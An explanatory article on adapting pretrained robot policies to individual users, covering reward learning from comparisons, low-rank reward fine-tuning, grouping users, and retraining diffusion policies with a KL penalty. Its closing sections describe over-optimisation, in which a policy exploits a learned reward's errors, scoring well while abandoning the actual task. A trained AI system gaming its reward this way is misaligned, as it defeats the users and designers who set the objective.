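# Adapting Pretrained Robot Policies to New User Preferences

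## What it means to adapt a robot to a new user

Adapting a pretrained robot policy to a new user means changing how the robot does a task it can already do, to suit that particular person. The policy is the trained controller that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, to what it does next. A company or laboratory usually trains the policy long before the user meets the robot, mostly by having it imitate human demonstrations. The user had no say in those demonstrations and may dislike the resulting behaviour. Recording new demonstrations for every user would be slow, since a single task usually needs 100 to 200 of them, according to *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025). Preference-based methods require less work from the user, typically a choice between two things the robot has just done.

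A user preference here means how a particular user wants a robot to do a task, as distinct from whether the robot does it. For example, a robot arm might carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. One user is in a hurry and wants the mug delivered quickly. Another wants the arm to keep the mug well away from the laptop, even if the trip takes longer. Both count the task as done once the mug stands on the far side. The laptop comes from *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), in which a person taught an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop in case of spills.

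### Preferences, tasks, environments and failures

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for personalised robots, defines a preference as a variable independent of the task goal that constrains how the robot reaches the goal without replacing it. If the user now wants the mug in the sink, that is a new task, not a new preference, and an arm that sets the mug on the table has failed, however gracefully it moved.

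Adapting to a new environment is a different problem, because the robot's input changes while the user's preferences stay the same. For example, someone might move the laptop or swap the mug for a taller one. Such changes alone can make a good policy fail. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that completed 96.8% and 98.6% of its runs on two standard sets of simulated tabletop tasks. When they altered the objects and scenes without retraining, average success fell to 45.1%. Asking a user about their preferences would not have addressed this drop, because no preferences had changed.

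Violating a preference is different from plain failure, which every user would object to. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use the mug example to distinguish the two. An arm that tilts the cup until coffee spills is doing the task incorrectly, while an arm that carries the cup higher above the table than the person likes is going against a personal preference. The person has a reason to push the arm in both cases, so the robot cannot determine from the push alone which problem prompted it.

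The boundary between a preference and a task is not always clear. For the instruction to put a mug on the table, Li and colleagues count "avoid a particular area of the table" as a preference about motion and "orient the handle outward" as a preference about skill. They also describe a user who likes to protect table surfaces, so the robot should choose a coaster. The coaster changes where the mug ends up, and one could fairly call that a new target, but they count it as a preference because the original goal still holds.

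### Why success and satisfaction need separate scores

Researchers report task success, which is whether the robot completed the task, separately from preference satisfaction, which is whether it did so as the user wanted. For example, a user may want a robot arm to deliver a mug of coffee without carrying it near a laptop. An arm that never picks up the mug would get a perfect score if it were judged only on the mug's distance from the laptop, even though it failed the task. An arm that sweeps the mug over the keyboard and sets it down neatly would complete the task but violate the user's preference.

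Li and colleagues give each run n a satisfaction label d(n) of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and count the label only if the run succeeded:

SA = (1/N) × Σ success(n) × d(n), where success(n) is 1 or 0 and N is the number of runs.

Suppose the arm delivers the mug in eight runs out of ten, four with a label of 1 and four with a label of 1/4. Task success is 80% and satisfaction is (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. Under this definition, satisfaction can never exceed success. A reader needs both numbers to interpret a low satisfaction score, because the arm may have gone against the user's preferences or it may have dropped the mug.

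Satisfying a user's preference can also reduce task success. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots the two separately while pushing policies towards faster or more roundabout motion, and reports that task success fell by 20% to 30% in the more aggressive simulated runs. A score combining the two could have shown steady progress despite that drop. Broader work on robot evaluation also criticises relying on success rate alone. *PACE-Bench* (2026) warns that it can hide important differences in behaviour, and *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) argues that it discards information already in the logs.

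A policy's success rate depends on the test conditions, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), deleting some extra parameters from the written instructions raised the success rates of two models by up to 51.7 percentage points, while those of eight others shifted by at most 8.2 points. An experiment on preferences has to keep the scene and the wording fixed. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an improvement to the user's feedback when it came from shorter instructions.

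### What a pretrained policy computes

Most of the policies in this field turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. The diffusion policy, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, is the older of the two main designs. In training, the computer takes a sequence of actions from a human demonstration, adds random noise to it, and adjusts a neural network until the network can predict the noise from the corrupted sequence and the robot's current observation. At run time the process goes the other way. The policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise that the network predicts:

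A(k−1) = α [A(k) − γ ε(O, A(k), k) + fresh noise]

Here A(k) is the action sequence with k cleaning steps left, O is the observation, ε is the network's prediction, and α and γ are fixed settings that control the step. After the last step, A(0) is a usable sequence. The robot carries out part of it, takes a new observation, and generates another sequence. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but needed only 10 on the real robot, which took about a tenth of a second to compute.

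Because the starting noise differs each time, the same policy can produce different valid behaviours in the same situation. In one test, a tool had to push a block from below and could go round it on the left or the right. The policy used both routes, but kept to one side within each run. Similarly, a pretrained policy moving the mug may sometimes pass in front of the laptop and sometimes behind it. If so, the user has two routes to choose between before adaptation starts.

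A flow-matching policy also turns noise into actions, but along a straighter path. Here ε is the starting noise, A is the demonstrated actions, and τ is time, which runs from 0 to 1. The training path is the straight line (1−τ)ε + τA, and the network learns the velocity along it, A − ε. At run time, the policy follows the predicted velocity in a few steps; Yu and colleagues use four.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *π0* (2024) fed two or three images, a command and the robot's joint angles into a network built on a language model, and produced a sequence of actions by flow matching. Some VLAs have since become much larger. The policy in *ScaleVLA* uses a frozen vision-language model with 552 billion parameters to process the images and instruction, and a smaller trained part to generate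 the motion. On simulated tabletop tasks, it predicts 16 actions at a time and executes eight before processing new images.

General-purpose models can now control robots too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performing manipulation tasks that VLAs used to handle. But it is slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), controlling a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds took 250 model calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, with the simulation paused while the model computed. Specialised policies are still better where a robot must react in fractions of a second.

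Because a VLA reads instructions, telling it to hurry may sometimes be enough. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained *π0.7* (2026) on prompts that describe how to do a task as well as what to do, including the desired speed and quality. But Li and colleagues found that some capable VLAs finished the task while ignoring the preference in the instruction. Preferences can also be hard to state precisely. "Well away from the laptop" could mean 20 centimetres or 50, and many people would find it easier to pick the right path when they see it than to specify it beforehand.

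### Trajectories, rewards and queries

A trajectory is one recorded sequence of the robot's states and actions, such as from when the arm grips the mug to when it lets go. A trajectory generated by the policy is also called a rollout. A query is a question for the user, usually about which of two trajectories they prefer. A reward is a number that represents how much the user likes a trajectory, and a reward model is a function learned from the user's answers that predicts the reward.

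In the simplest version, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

where ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its features and ω holds the user's weights. The designers supply the features and the robot has to find the weights. Say the features are travel time and the closest approach to the laptop. The hurried user loses half a point per second and does not care about distance. The careful user loses 0.4 points per second and gains one point for every 10 centimetres of clearance. Two trajectories then come out as follows.

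| Trajectory | Time | Closest approach | Reward, hurried user | Reward, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 s | 10 cm | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Wide | 6 s | 40 cm | −3.0 | 1.6 |

The same two successful motions rank in opposite order. The choice of features matters a lot here, because if nobody had thought to measure distance to the laptop, no setting of ω could express what the careful user wants. Letting a neural network learn its own features avoids this problem, but more functions then fit the same evidence. Bobu and colleagues point out that when a person demonstrates one detour round a laptop, the robot can't tell whether they want to avoid the laptop or just like curved paths.

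### From rewards to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so the robot needs a model of how rewards turn into answers. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. For trajectories A and B,

P(user picks A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability that a user picks one path over another depends only on the difference in reward between them. If the difference is 0, the user picks each path half the time. In the table, the hurried user's reward is 1 point higher for the direct path, so they pick it 73% of the time. The careful user's reward is 2.2 points higher for the wide path, so they pick it 90% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the model to deep networks,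 compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer rewards from a user's answers and to estimate how reliable those answers are. More than a quarter of the hurried user's answers to this query would favor the option with the lower reward. The formula's error rate approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but real people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano's team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of the expected answer at 95%.

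### The adaptation loop

Together, these pieces form a loop. The robot shows some behaviour, asks the user about it, updates its estimate of the reward, changes its behaviour to match, and starts again.

The robot updates its belief about the user with Bayes' rule. Suppose the new user must be either the hurried person or the careful one, with even odds. The robot shows the direct and the wide trajectory, and the user picks the wide one. A careful user does that with probability 0.90 and a hurried one with probability 0.27, so the chance that this user is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.27), or 0.77. A second answer with the same probabilities raises it to 0.92. Real systems use a probability distribution over a continuous range of weights instead of two candidates, but they update it the same way. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) built *APReL*, a software library for this kind of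 learning, around this cycle of choosing a query, getting a response and updating the belief.

Methods differ most in how they change the robot's behaviour. Christiano's system simultaneously trained the policy on the current reward estimate, collected people's comparisons of clips of its latest attempts, and trained the reward model on those comparisons. Chen and colleagues begin with a pretrained diffusion policy, collect rollouts and labels, fit a reward model, and then use it to retrain the policy. Rho and colleagues use no explicit reward model. Their user selects the best trajectories from a batch, and the next policy is biased towards those.

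### What the loop costs

Each turn of the loop requires answers from the user, trials on the robot, and computation. A method can often use less of one by using more of another. Rho and colleagues gave their method and FDPP the same number of labels, but FDPP needed about twice as many robot trials because it gathers extra experience after learning the reward. In their VLA experiments, each round of adaptation took 3,000 training steps on a single graphics card.

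Answers are usually the scarcest of these. Computation can be bought and a simulator can run trials unattended, but answers require the user's attention, and a robot that serves many people has to ask each of them. It may have to ask the same person twice, since, as Losey and colleagues note, what people want can change from task to task and even from day to day. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer a query about clips of one or two seconds, and training a behaviour took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That is tolerable as paid work, but it is a lot to ask of someone who just wants to use the robot for an everyday task.

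The number of trials can matter more on a physical robot, because trials happen in real time and somebody has to reset the objects between them. Rho and colleagues used 150 labelled trajectories to make a real arm nearly twice as fast at moving a cube onto a plate, starting from about 20 seconds per attempt. That comes to less than an hour of motion, not counting resets, but a user who watched every attempt at normal speed would spend that time too, so reducing the number of trials would also save some of the user's time.

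A user's choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, so telling apart 1,000 candidate rewards takes at least ten answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and the user never errs. Many questions give far less than one bit. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that knows only that its owner likes to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. If the car tries to halve that range by asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, the answer gives almost no information, because no person can feel the difference. Many methods therefore choose each query by its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward once the user has replied.

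## Learning a new user's reward from few comparisons

To fit a reward model, a robot searches for the function that makes the user's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer adds to a total called the cross-entropy loss, and training tries to make that total small:

L = −Σ log P(chosen over rejected) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[R(chosen) − R(rejected)]))

The sum runs over all labelled pairs and uses the natural logarithm. A pair adds almost nothing if the model gives the chosen trajectory a much higher reward than the rejected one. It adds about 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and roughly the difference between them if the rejected trajectory's reward is much higher.

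### One step of fitting, by hand

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, one step of gradient descent on a single answer is

new ω = ω + η (1 − P) [Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)]

where η is a small step size and P is the probability that the model gave to the user's answer. The weights move towards the features of the chosen trajectory, and they move further when the model had thought the answer unlikely.

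The direct and wide paths past the laptop have features (4, 1) and (6, 4), with time in seconds and clearance in units of 10 cm. The robot has no data from this user yet, so both weights are 0 and P is 0.5. The user picks the wide path. The difference in features is (2, 3), and with η = 0.1 the new weights are 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 3), or (0.1, 0.15). The wide path now scores 0.65 more than the direct one. The model's probability for the user's answer rises from 50% to 66%, and the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.42.

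But the weight on time is now positive, which would mean the user likes slow trips. The wide path was both slower and further from the laptop, so we can't tell from one answer which of the two the user liked. Suppose the robot next shows the wide path at two speeds, taking 4 and 6 seconds, and the user picks the faster. The difference in features is (−2, 0) and the model had given this answer a 45% chance, so the step moves the weight on time from 0.1 to −0.01, correcting its sign.

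### What the answers leave open

If the robot had kept asking about the same two paths, more answers would not have helped. The careful user, with weights of −0.4 on time and 1 on clearance, scores the wide path 2.2 points higher. So does someone who loves slow motion and does not care about the laptop, with weights of 1.1 and 0. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves for text and image models that comparisons give information only along the directions in which the options differ, so the number of answers alone does not determine how much uncertainty remains. The same confounding can cause further errors when a robot reuses the reward on another task.

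Better questions can separate time from clearance, but no comparison can reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward. Adding 10 points to every reward leaves the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this ambiguity by making the scores of all options sum to zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed set of options, the fit is unique up to that constant only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. If one option had won all its comparisons, raising its reward further would always improve the fit.

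The constant is harmless when the robot only ranks whole trajectories, but it can cause trouble in a neural reward model that scores each time step separately. If all the clips are 50 steps long, adding 0.1 to every step adds 5 to every clip's total and changes no answers. But if the robot's later attempts can vary in length, a policy trained on this reward earns an extra 0.1 for each additional step it takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing fragments of any length determines the constant, given unlimited answers and a known level of noise.

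The level of noise is usually not known, and that leaves the scale of the reward open too. Shen and colleagues include a temperature τ in the choice rule:

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]/τ))

A user has a 90% chance of picking the wide path whether it leads by 2.2 points with τ = 1 or by 4.4 points with τ = 2. The robot therefore cannot tell a user with strong feelings and erratic answers from one with milder feelings and steadier answers. Shen and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses a linear reward for robots, caps the length of the weight vector at one.

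Doubling every reward does not change which trajectory is best, but the scale matters when a method weighs the learned reward against something else, such as the original task reward or a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. The relative sizes of the differences in reward matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. For example, a slightly quicker route past the laptop might hit it one time in fifty. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much worse a collision is, which a ranking does not show. Perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order of the options, but under the Bradley–Terry model the rate of mistakes also reveals the size of the gap, because mistakes are more common when two options are close in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which real people's answers may not have.

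### Named features or a neural network

A linear reward over two named features has only two weights, which a handful of well-chosen questions can determine. *DAPPER* (2025) found that the number of queries needed tended to rise as it went from two features to four and six, partly because trajectories become harder to tell apart when many things vary at once. Still, learning a couple of dozen weights can be manageable. Shen and colleagues fitted between 16 and 29 weights to 100 comparisons from each simulated user, and mixed specialised language models in those proportions. These mixtures beat an equal mix in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task.

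A linear reward can't capture a preference about something its features don't measure, and *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that good features are hard to design. A user who cares about something unmeasured gives answers that look like noise. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot checks whether its features can explain the person's input and, if they can't, asks the person to teach it a new feature.

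A neural reward model works from raw states and actions instead of named features, but it has far more to learn. The reward network in *FLoRA*, by Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), is small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 256 units, but it has 131,072 weights between those layers alone. Training it from scratch took 500 queries for simulated walking robots, 5,000 for closing a drawer and 20,000 for pressing a button. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano's contractors needed, 20,000 queries would take one person 17 to 28 hours. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) used a Gaussian process as a compromise, which can fit curved relationships without a neural network's many parameters, but it still started from hand-designed features.

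Few people would answer 20,000 questions to set up a household robot. A company might pay to collect that many answers once, and the practical question is how much they would help the robot learn the next user's preferences.

### Changing a pretrained reward only slightly

Marta and colleagues found that continuing to train a pretrained reward model on a new user's comparisons can destroy what it had learned about the task, a problem they called catastrophic reward forgetting. In one test, a simulated arm had already learned to close a drawer, and 200 new comparisons favoured approaching it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high scores only to a narrow band of situations. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but might push the table instead of the drawer.

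This happens because a few hundred comparisons cover only a small part of what the robot can encounter. The loss depends only on the clips that the user saw, so it doesn't constrain the reward elsewhere. The reward model has over 100,000 adjustable weights, so it can fit the new answers in countless ways, many of which ruin its scores for everything else.

*FLoRA* freezes the pretrained weights and learns a restricted correction. If W is one of the network's weight matrices and x is the input to that layer, the adapted layer computes

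h = W x + B A x

where A is a wide, short matrix and B a tall, narrow one. Their product has the same shape as W but a low rank, which means it can respond to only a few combinations of the layer's inputs. Marta and colleagues used a rank of 16. For a 256-by-256 matrix, that leaves 8,192 numbers to learn instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the old one before the first answer arrives. A single multiplier on the correction controls the balance: in their tests on a simulated running robot, turning it up satisfied the new preference more and the original task less.

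They tested the method on six simulated tasks, each with two label budgets. A program answered the queries, with an error rate of about 10%. The new preferences were simple, such as keeping the arm out of the left half of the scene or, for the walking robot, raising the body high. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. Higher is better throughout, so −4 beats −11.

| Task | Labels | Task score, FLoRA | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Preference score, FLoRA | Preference score, ordinary fine-tuning |
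|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Close drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −4 | −11 |
| Press button | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Walk | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walk | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |
| Run | 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |

*FLoRA* kept a higher task score than ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that it reduces forgetting. It matched the user's preference better in eight comparisons and worse in four, three of which were at the smaller budget. A frozen reward protects the task partly by limiting change, so very few answers may not be enough to learn the user's preference.

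*FLoRA*'s margin was also smaller over SURF, a stronger earlier method that gets more training data by cropping clips and adding the model's own confident predictions as extra labels. SURF matched or beat *FLoRA*'s task score in four of the twelve cases. Combining the two methods gave a higher task score than SURF alone every time.

Marta and colleagues say that their method often needs fewer than 100 human preferences. That holds for the simulated walking and running robots, where they used as few as 20. Both robot-arm preferences took more, with at least 200 labels in simulation and 200 for a real arm that had to close a drawer slowly. Teaching a real four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on one side took 100. A program again answered the queries in both real-robot tasks, although the researchers saw no difference when they answered the queries themselves.

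On the four-legged robot, *FLoRA* succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts and nearly hit the person in 10%. SURF succeeded in 75% but had near-collisions in 40%. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in only 10%. The real arm moved more slowly with *FLoRA* than with the other methods and pushed the drawer furthest, though only 2.6 cm. No method closed the drawer, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

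Reusing a reward model reduces the number of comparisons a new user has to answer, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to train a policy. For consistency, Marta and colleagues trained the policies from scratch in every experiment and reused only the reward model. The policies for the real robots needed a million simulated time steps.

### Learning the features before the preferences

*FLoRA* assumes that the old reward model already responds to whatever the new user cares about, or nearly so. An older approach is to learn what people notice about a robot's motion before asking what they prefer. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most alike. People may judge two paths similar, even if they look very different on screen, because both keep a mug low and far from a laptop.

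A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, its learned features, and training pulls similar trajectories together. For an answer in which A and P are alike and N is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists of features and m is a safety margin. Say m is 1, A and P are 1.0 apart, and A and N are 1.5 apart. The loss is 0.5, so training moves P closer or N further away until N is at least a full unit more distant than P. A and P then swap roles, since neither is special. Once the features are ready, the robot freezes them and fits each user's reward on top, with the same cross-entropy loss as before.

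Similarity answers have an advantage over pretraining on other users' preferences. Someone in a hurry ignores the laptop, so the network learns nothing about it from their preferences, but they can still see that one path passes close to it and another does not. In simulations with a robot arm, *SIRL* had to find four relevant features in an input of 2,037 numbers. It predicted new preferences better than every alternative when given 1,000 similarity queries, but no better than chance when given 100. Pretraining on other users' preferences often did worse than starting from random weights, probably because the network had learned features that only happened to correlate with those users' choices.

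In a user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity and 100 preference queries. The shared features were about twice as good as a random network's at recovering height above the table and distance from the laptop. They worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of training. But the effect was much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers had told participants which two features mattered and which preference to act on. Some participants also struggled to judge similarity when both features changed at once.

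A thousand answers is a lot to collect, even when many people share the work. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead let 25 people browse a large library of videos, sounds and head movements to customise a small wheeled robot. They treated the items a person tried out as similar to each other and different from the ones the person skipped, and trained with the same kind of loss. Each trial took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for answering an explicit query, and people had their own reason to browse.

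The features were tested on 42 other people. For videos and sounds, the best version predicted these people's choices more accurately than the alternatives. For head movements, a random network did just as well when its output was fed into a neural reward model. Head movements are the closest thing in the study to arm motion, so it is unclear how much this approach would help with a preference about carrying a mug.

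### Sharing a few rewards among many users

If many users want roughly the same thing, they can share a reward model as well as features. Each user then needs to give only enough answers to show which group they belong to. Kim, Lee and colleagues call their version of this idea PREC (*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, 2026).

PREC uses simpler feedback than comparisons. Each user labels single clips as good or bad, and the model sets the chance of "good" at 1/(1 + exp(−R)). This removes the constant that comparisons leave open, since a reward of zero now means that the user is equally likely to say either. Training then goes through four stages:

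1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, using everyone's trajectories and no labels. Its internal features then stay fixed.
2. Each of K reward models, built on those features, computes how probable it makes a given user's labels. The user joins the group whose model fits best.
3. Each reward model trains on its own group's labels at full weight and on everyone else's at a weight of 0.05. Stages 2 and 3 repeat eight times.
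4. For each group, the system trains one policy on recorded data, using that group's reward.

Stage 2 uses Bayes' rule to infer which group a user belongs to, just as a robot does to infer whether a user is hurried or careful. If two groups are equally likely beforehand, and their reward models give the user's labels joint probabilities of 0.56 and 0.20, the probability that the user belongs to the first group is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.20), or about 74%.

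Giving a small weight to labels from users outside a group keeps the group's reward model from overfitting when the group is tiny. With 30 users, 50 labels each and five groups, an average group has 300 labels of its own, and the outside labels add the equivalent of 60 more. On one simulated walking robot, removing the outside labels lowered the worst-off users' scores from 0.48 to 0.36.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. The 30 users were programs, each with its own weights on three qualities, such as stable posture and energy efficiency. A user's welfare is their own score, between 0 and 1, for the policy that serves them. Three measures summarise welfare across users: the mean, the mean over the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare. If seven users in ten score 0.8 and three score 0.2, the mean is 0.62, the worst-off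 average is 0.2, and the geometric mean is 0.53. If everyone scored 0.6 instead, the mean would be slightly lower and the other two measures higher.

With 50 or 100 error-free labels per user, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures for all four robots, beating both a single reward for everybody and a separate reward for each person. This pattern mostly held when errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But with 500 labels per user on a simulated hopping robot, separate models had the highest mean and geometric mean, so grouping helps mainly when feedback is scarce.

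Kim and colleagues also argue that a small number of policies is easier to validate. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and repeating these for each patient's own policy would be impractical. With PREC, the manufacturer chooses the number of policies, K, in advance and tests only those. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the cost of validation. A manufacturer would still have to show that a shared policy is safe for everyone who uses it, so validating three policies may cost more than a tenth of what validating thirty would.

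Grouping users works less well for those with unusual preferences. On the four-legged robot, PREC's mean welfare was 0.47, but the worst-off 30% of users averaged 0.17. On the hopping robot with few labels, a single shared reward worked about as well as grouping, or better, for the worst-off users.

Suppose the groups for the mug task are "hurried" and "careful", and a new user wants the arm to keep a favourite mug low so that it survives a drop. PREC still has to assign this user to a group, and it can do so with high confidence even when both groups' rewards fit badly. If one group's model makes the user's labels 100 times more probable than the other's, the user has a 99% probability of belonging to that group, even if a coin toss would have predicted the labels better. Comparing the fit with a coin toss would at least flag the problem. More answers from this user would barely change the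 robot's behaviour, because they mostly help choose between policies that both ignore height. A small personal correction to the group's reward, as in *FLoRA*, might help, but the robot would then need a new policy for that one user, which the manufacturer would have to validate.

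## Retraining the policy on the learned reward

A reward model only scores behaviour, so the robot still needs a way to act on the scores. One option is to retrain the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries many actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. FDPP, the method that Chen and colleagues built for diffusion policies, does this in four steps:

1. The pretrained policy performs the task repeatedly, producing a set of rollouts.
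2. A person looks at random pairs of states from these rollouts and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A reward model learns to score single states from these labels, using the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to raise the score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy.

A state is a single moment, such as the mug hanging 10 cm from the laptop. The reward for a sequence of actions is the sum of the scores of the states it leads to. Unlike a choice between two whole trajectories, labels on single moments show where in the motion the user objects. But a still image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so these labels suit the careful user better than the hurried one.

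### Each denoising step as a decision

Reinforcement learning usually needs the probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. This is hard to compute for a diffusion policy because many denoising paths can end in the same actions. The probability of a single denoising step is easy to compute, though, because each step samples from a Gaussian with a mean predicted by the network and a known variance.

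Chen and colleagues therefore treat every denoising step as a separate decision, as earlier work on image generators had done. The situation is the robot's observation O together with the partly cleaned action sequence A(k). The decision is the slightly cleaner sequence A(k−1). The reward r arrives only after the last step. The gradient of the expected reward is then

∇J = E[ r(O, A) × Σ ∇ log p(A(k−1) | A(k), O) ]

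where the sum runs over the denoising steps. Each term in the sum is the change to the weights that would make that step more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to apply it. If one action sequence earns 3 and another earns 1, training pushes up both, but the first three times as hard. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the second tends to lose ground. FDPP uses 50 denoising steps during this training and a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

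### The KL penalty

The full objective subtracts a cost for departing from the pretrained policy:

J = E[ r(O, A) − α Σ KL( p_new(A(k−1) | A(k), O) ‖ p_pre(A(k−1) | A(k), O) ) ]

The KL divergence at each step is zero when the new and pretrained policies assign the same probabilities to the step's possible results, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. If both policies add the same amount of noise, it equals the squared distance between their average results divided by twice the noise variance, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. The divergence between the final action sequences is much harder to calculate, but the sum over steps is an upper bound on it.

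Chen and colleagues print this penalty with a plus sign in an objective they maximise, which would reward the policy for moving away from the original policy. Their results are consistent with a minus sign, since a larger α kept the policy closer to the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the penalty and explains that a policy maximising the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

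The effect of α is easiest to see if we imagine the policy choosing a whole trajectory ξ at once. The best policy under the penalty is then

π_new(ξ) ∝ π_pre(ξ) × exp(R(ξ)/α)

Suppose the pretrained arm takes the direct path past the laptop 80% of the time and the wide path 20%, and the careful user's reward is 2.2 points higher for the wide path. The new policy takes the wide path 28% of the time with α = 5, 69% with α = 1, and 95% with α = 0.5. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving α.

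### FDPP's simulated experiments

Chen and colleagues tested three preferences in simulation. In Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the new preference was to keep the tool out of one corner of the workspace. The other two preferences applied to stacking a red block on a green one. One was to centre the blocks, and the other was to turn them to the same angle. Each reward model used 1,024 labelled pairs of states. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would need 51 to 85 minutes to label the pairs for each preference, although still images may take less time.

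| Preference | Preference measure, before and after | Task success, before and after | Average length in steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid the corner | 0% → 100% of runs | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 |
| Stacking: centre the blocks | final offset 3.91 → 0.94 cm | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 |
| Stacking: match the angles | final difference 33.0° → 21.2° | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 |

The paper's text describes the first number for Push-T as the share of runs that entered the forbidden corner, which would mean training sent every run into it. The numbers make sense only as the share of runs that stayed out, as the paper's pictures and conclusions also indicate.

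On that reading, every run of the pretrained policy entered the corner, so a person comparing whole runs would never have seen one that avoided it. Comparing single states solved this problem, because even those runs included states outside the corner. The retrained policy always stayed out of the corner, but it took twice as long and failed more often.

Success improved in both stacking tasks, probably because a well-placed block is less likely to fall. These preferences help the robot do the task, so the improvement is little evidence of what happens when preferences compete with the task, as in Push-T. Chen and colleagues also write that both stacking policies became quicker, but in their figures the centring policy took longer.

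The results show that FDPP can change behaviour a great deal, but the researchers chose the preferences themselves, and each was simple enough to measure with a single quantity, such as an angle or a position. The tables give no margins of error.

### When the policy over-optimises the reward

Over-optimisation means raising a learned reward beyond the point where behaviour stops improving. It can happen even if the reward model has learned the preference perfectly. In Push-T, for example, the reward depends only on the tool's position, so a tool left in the opposite corner could score well without touching the block. Only the KL penalty ties the policy to the original task.

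Chen and colleagues retrained the Push-T policy with the weight α set to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. With a large weight, the tool hardly changed its route. With small weights, the policy followed the learned reward more closely, but success fell sharply as it lost the ability to do the task. The pattern was less clear in the stacking tasks, so a weight that works for one preference may not suit another. Testing all seven weights would mean training seven policies for each new user, and the researchers leave automatic tuning to future work.

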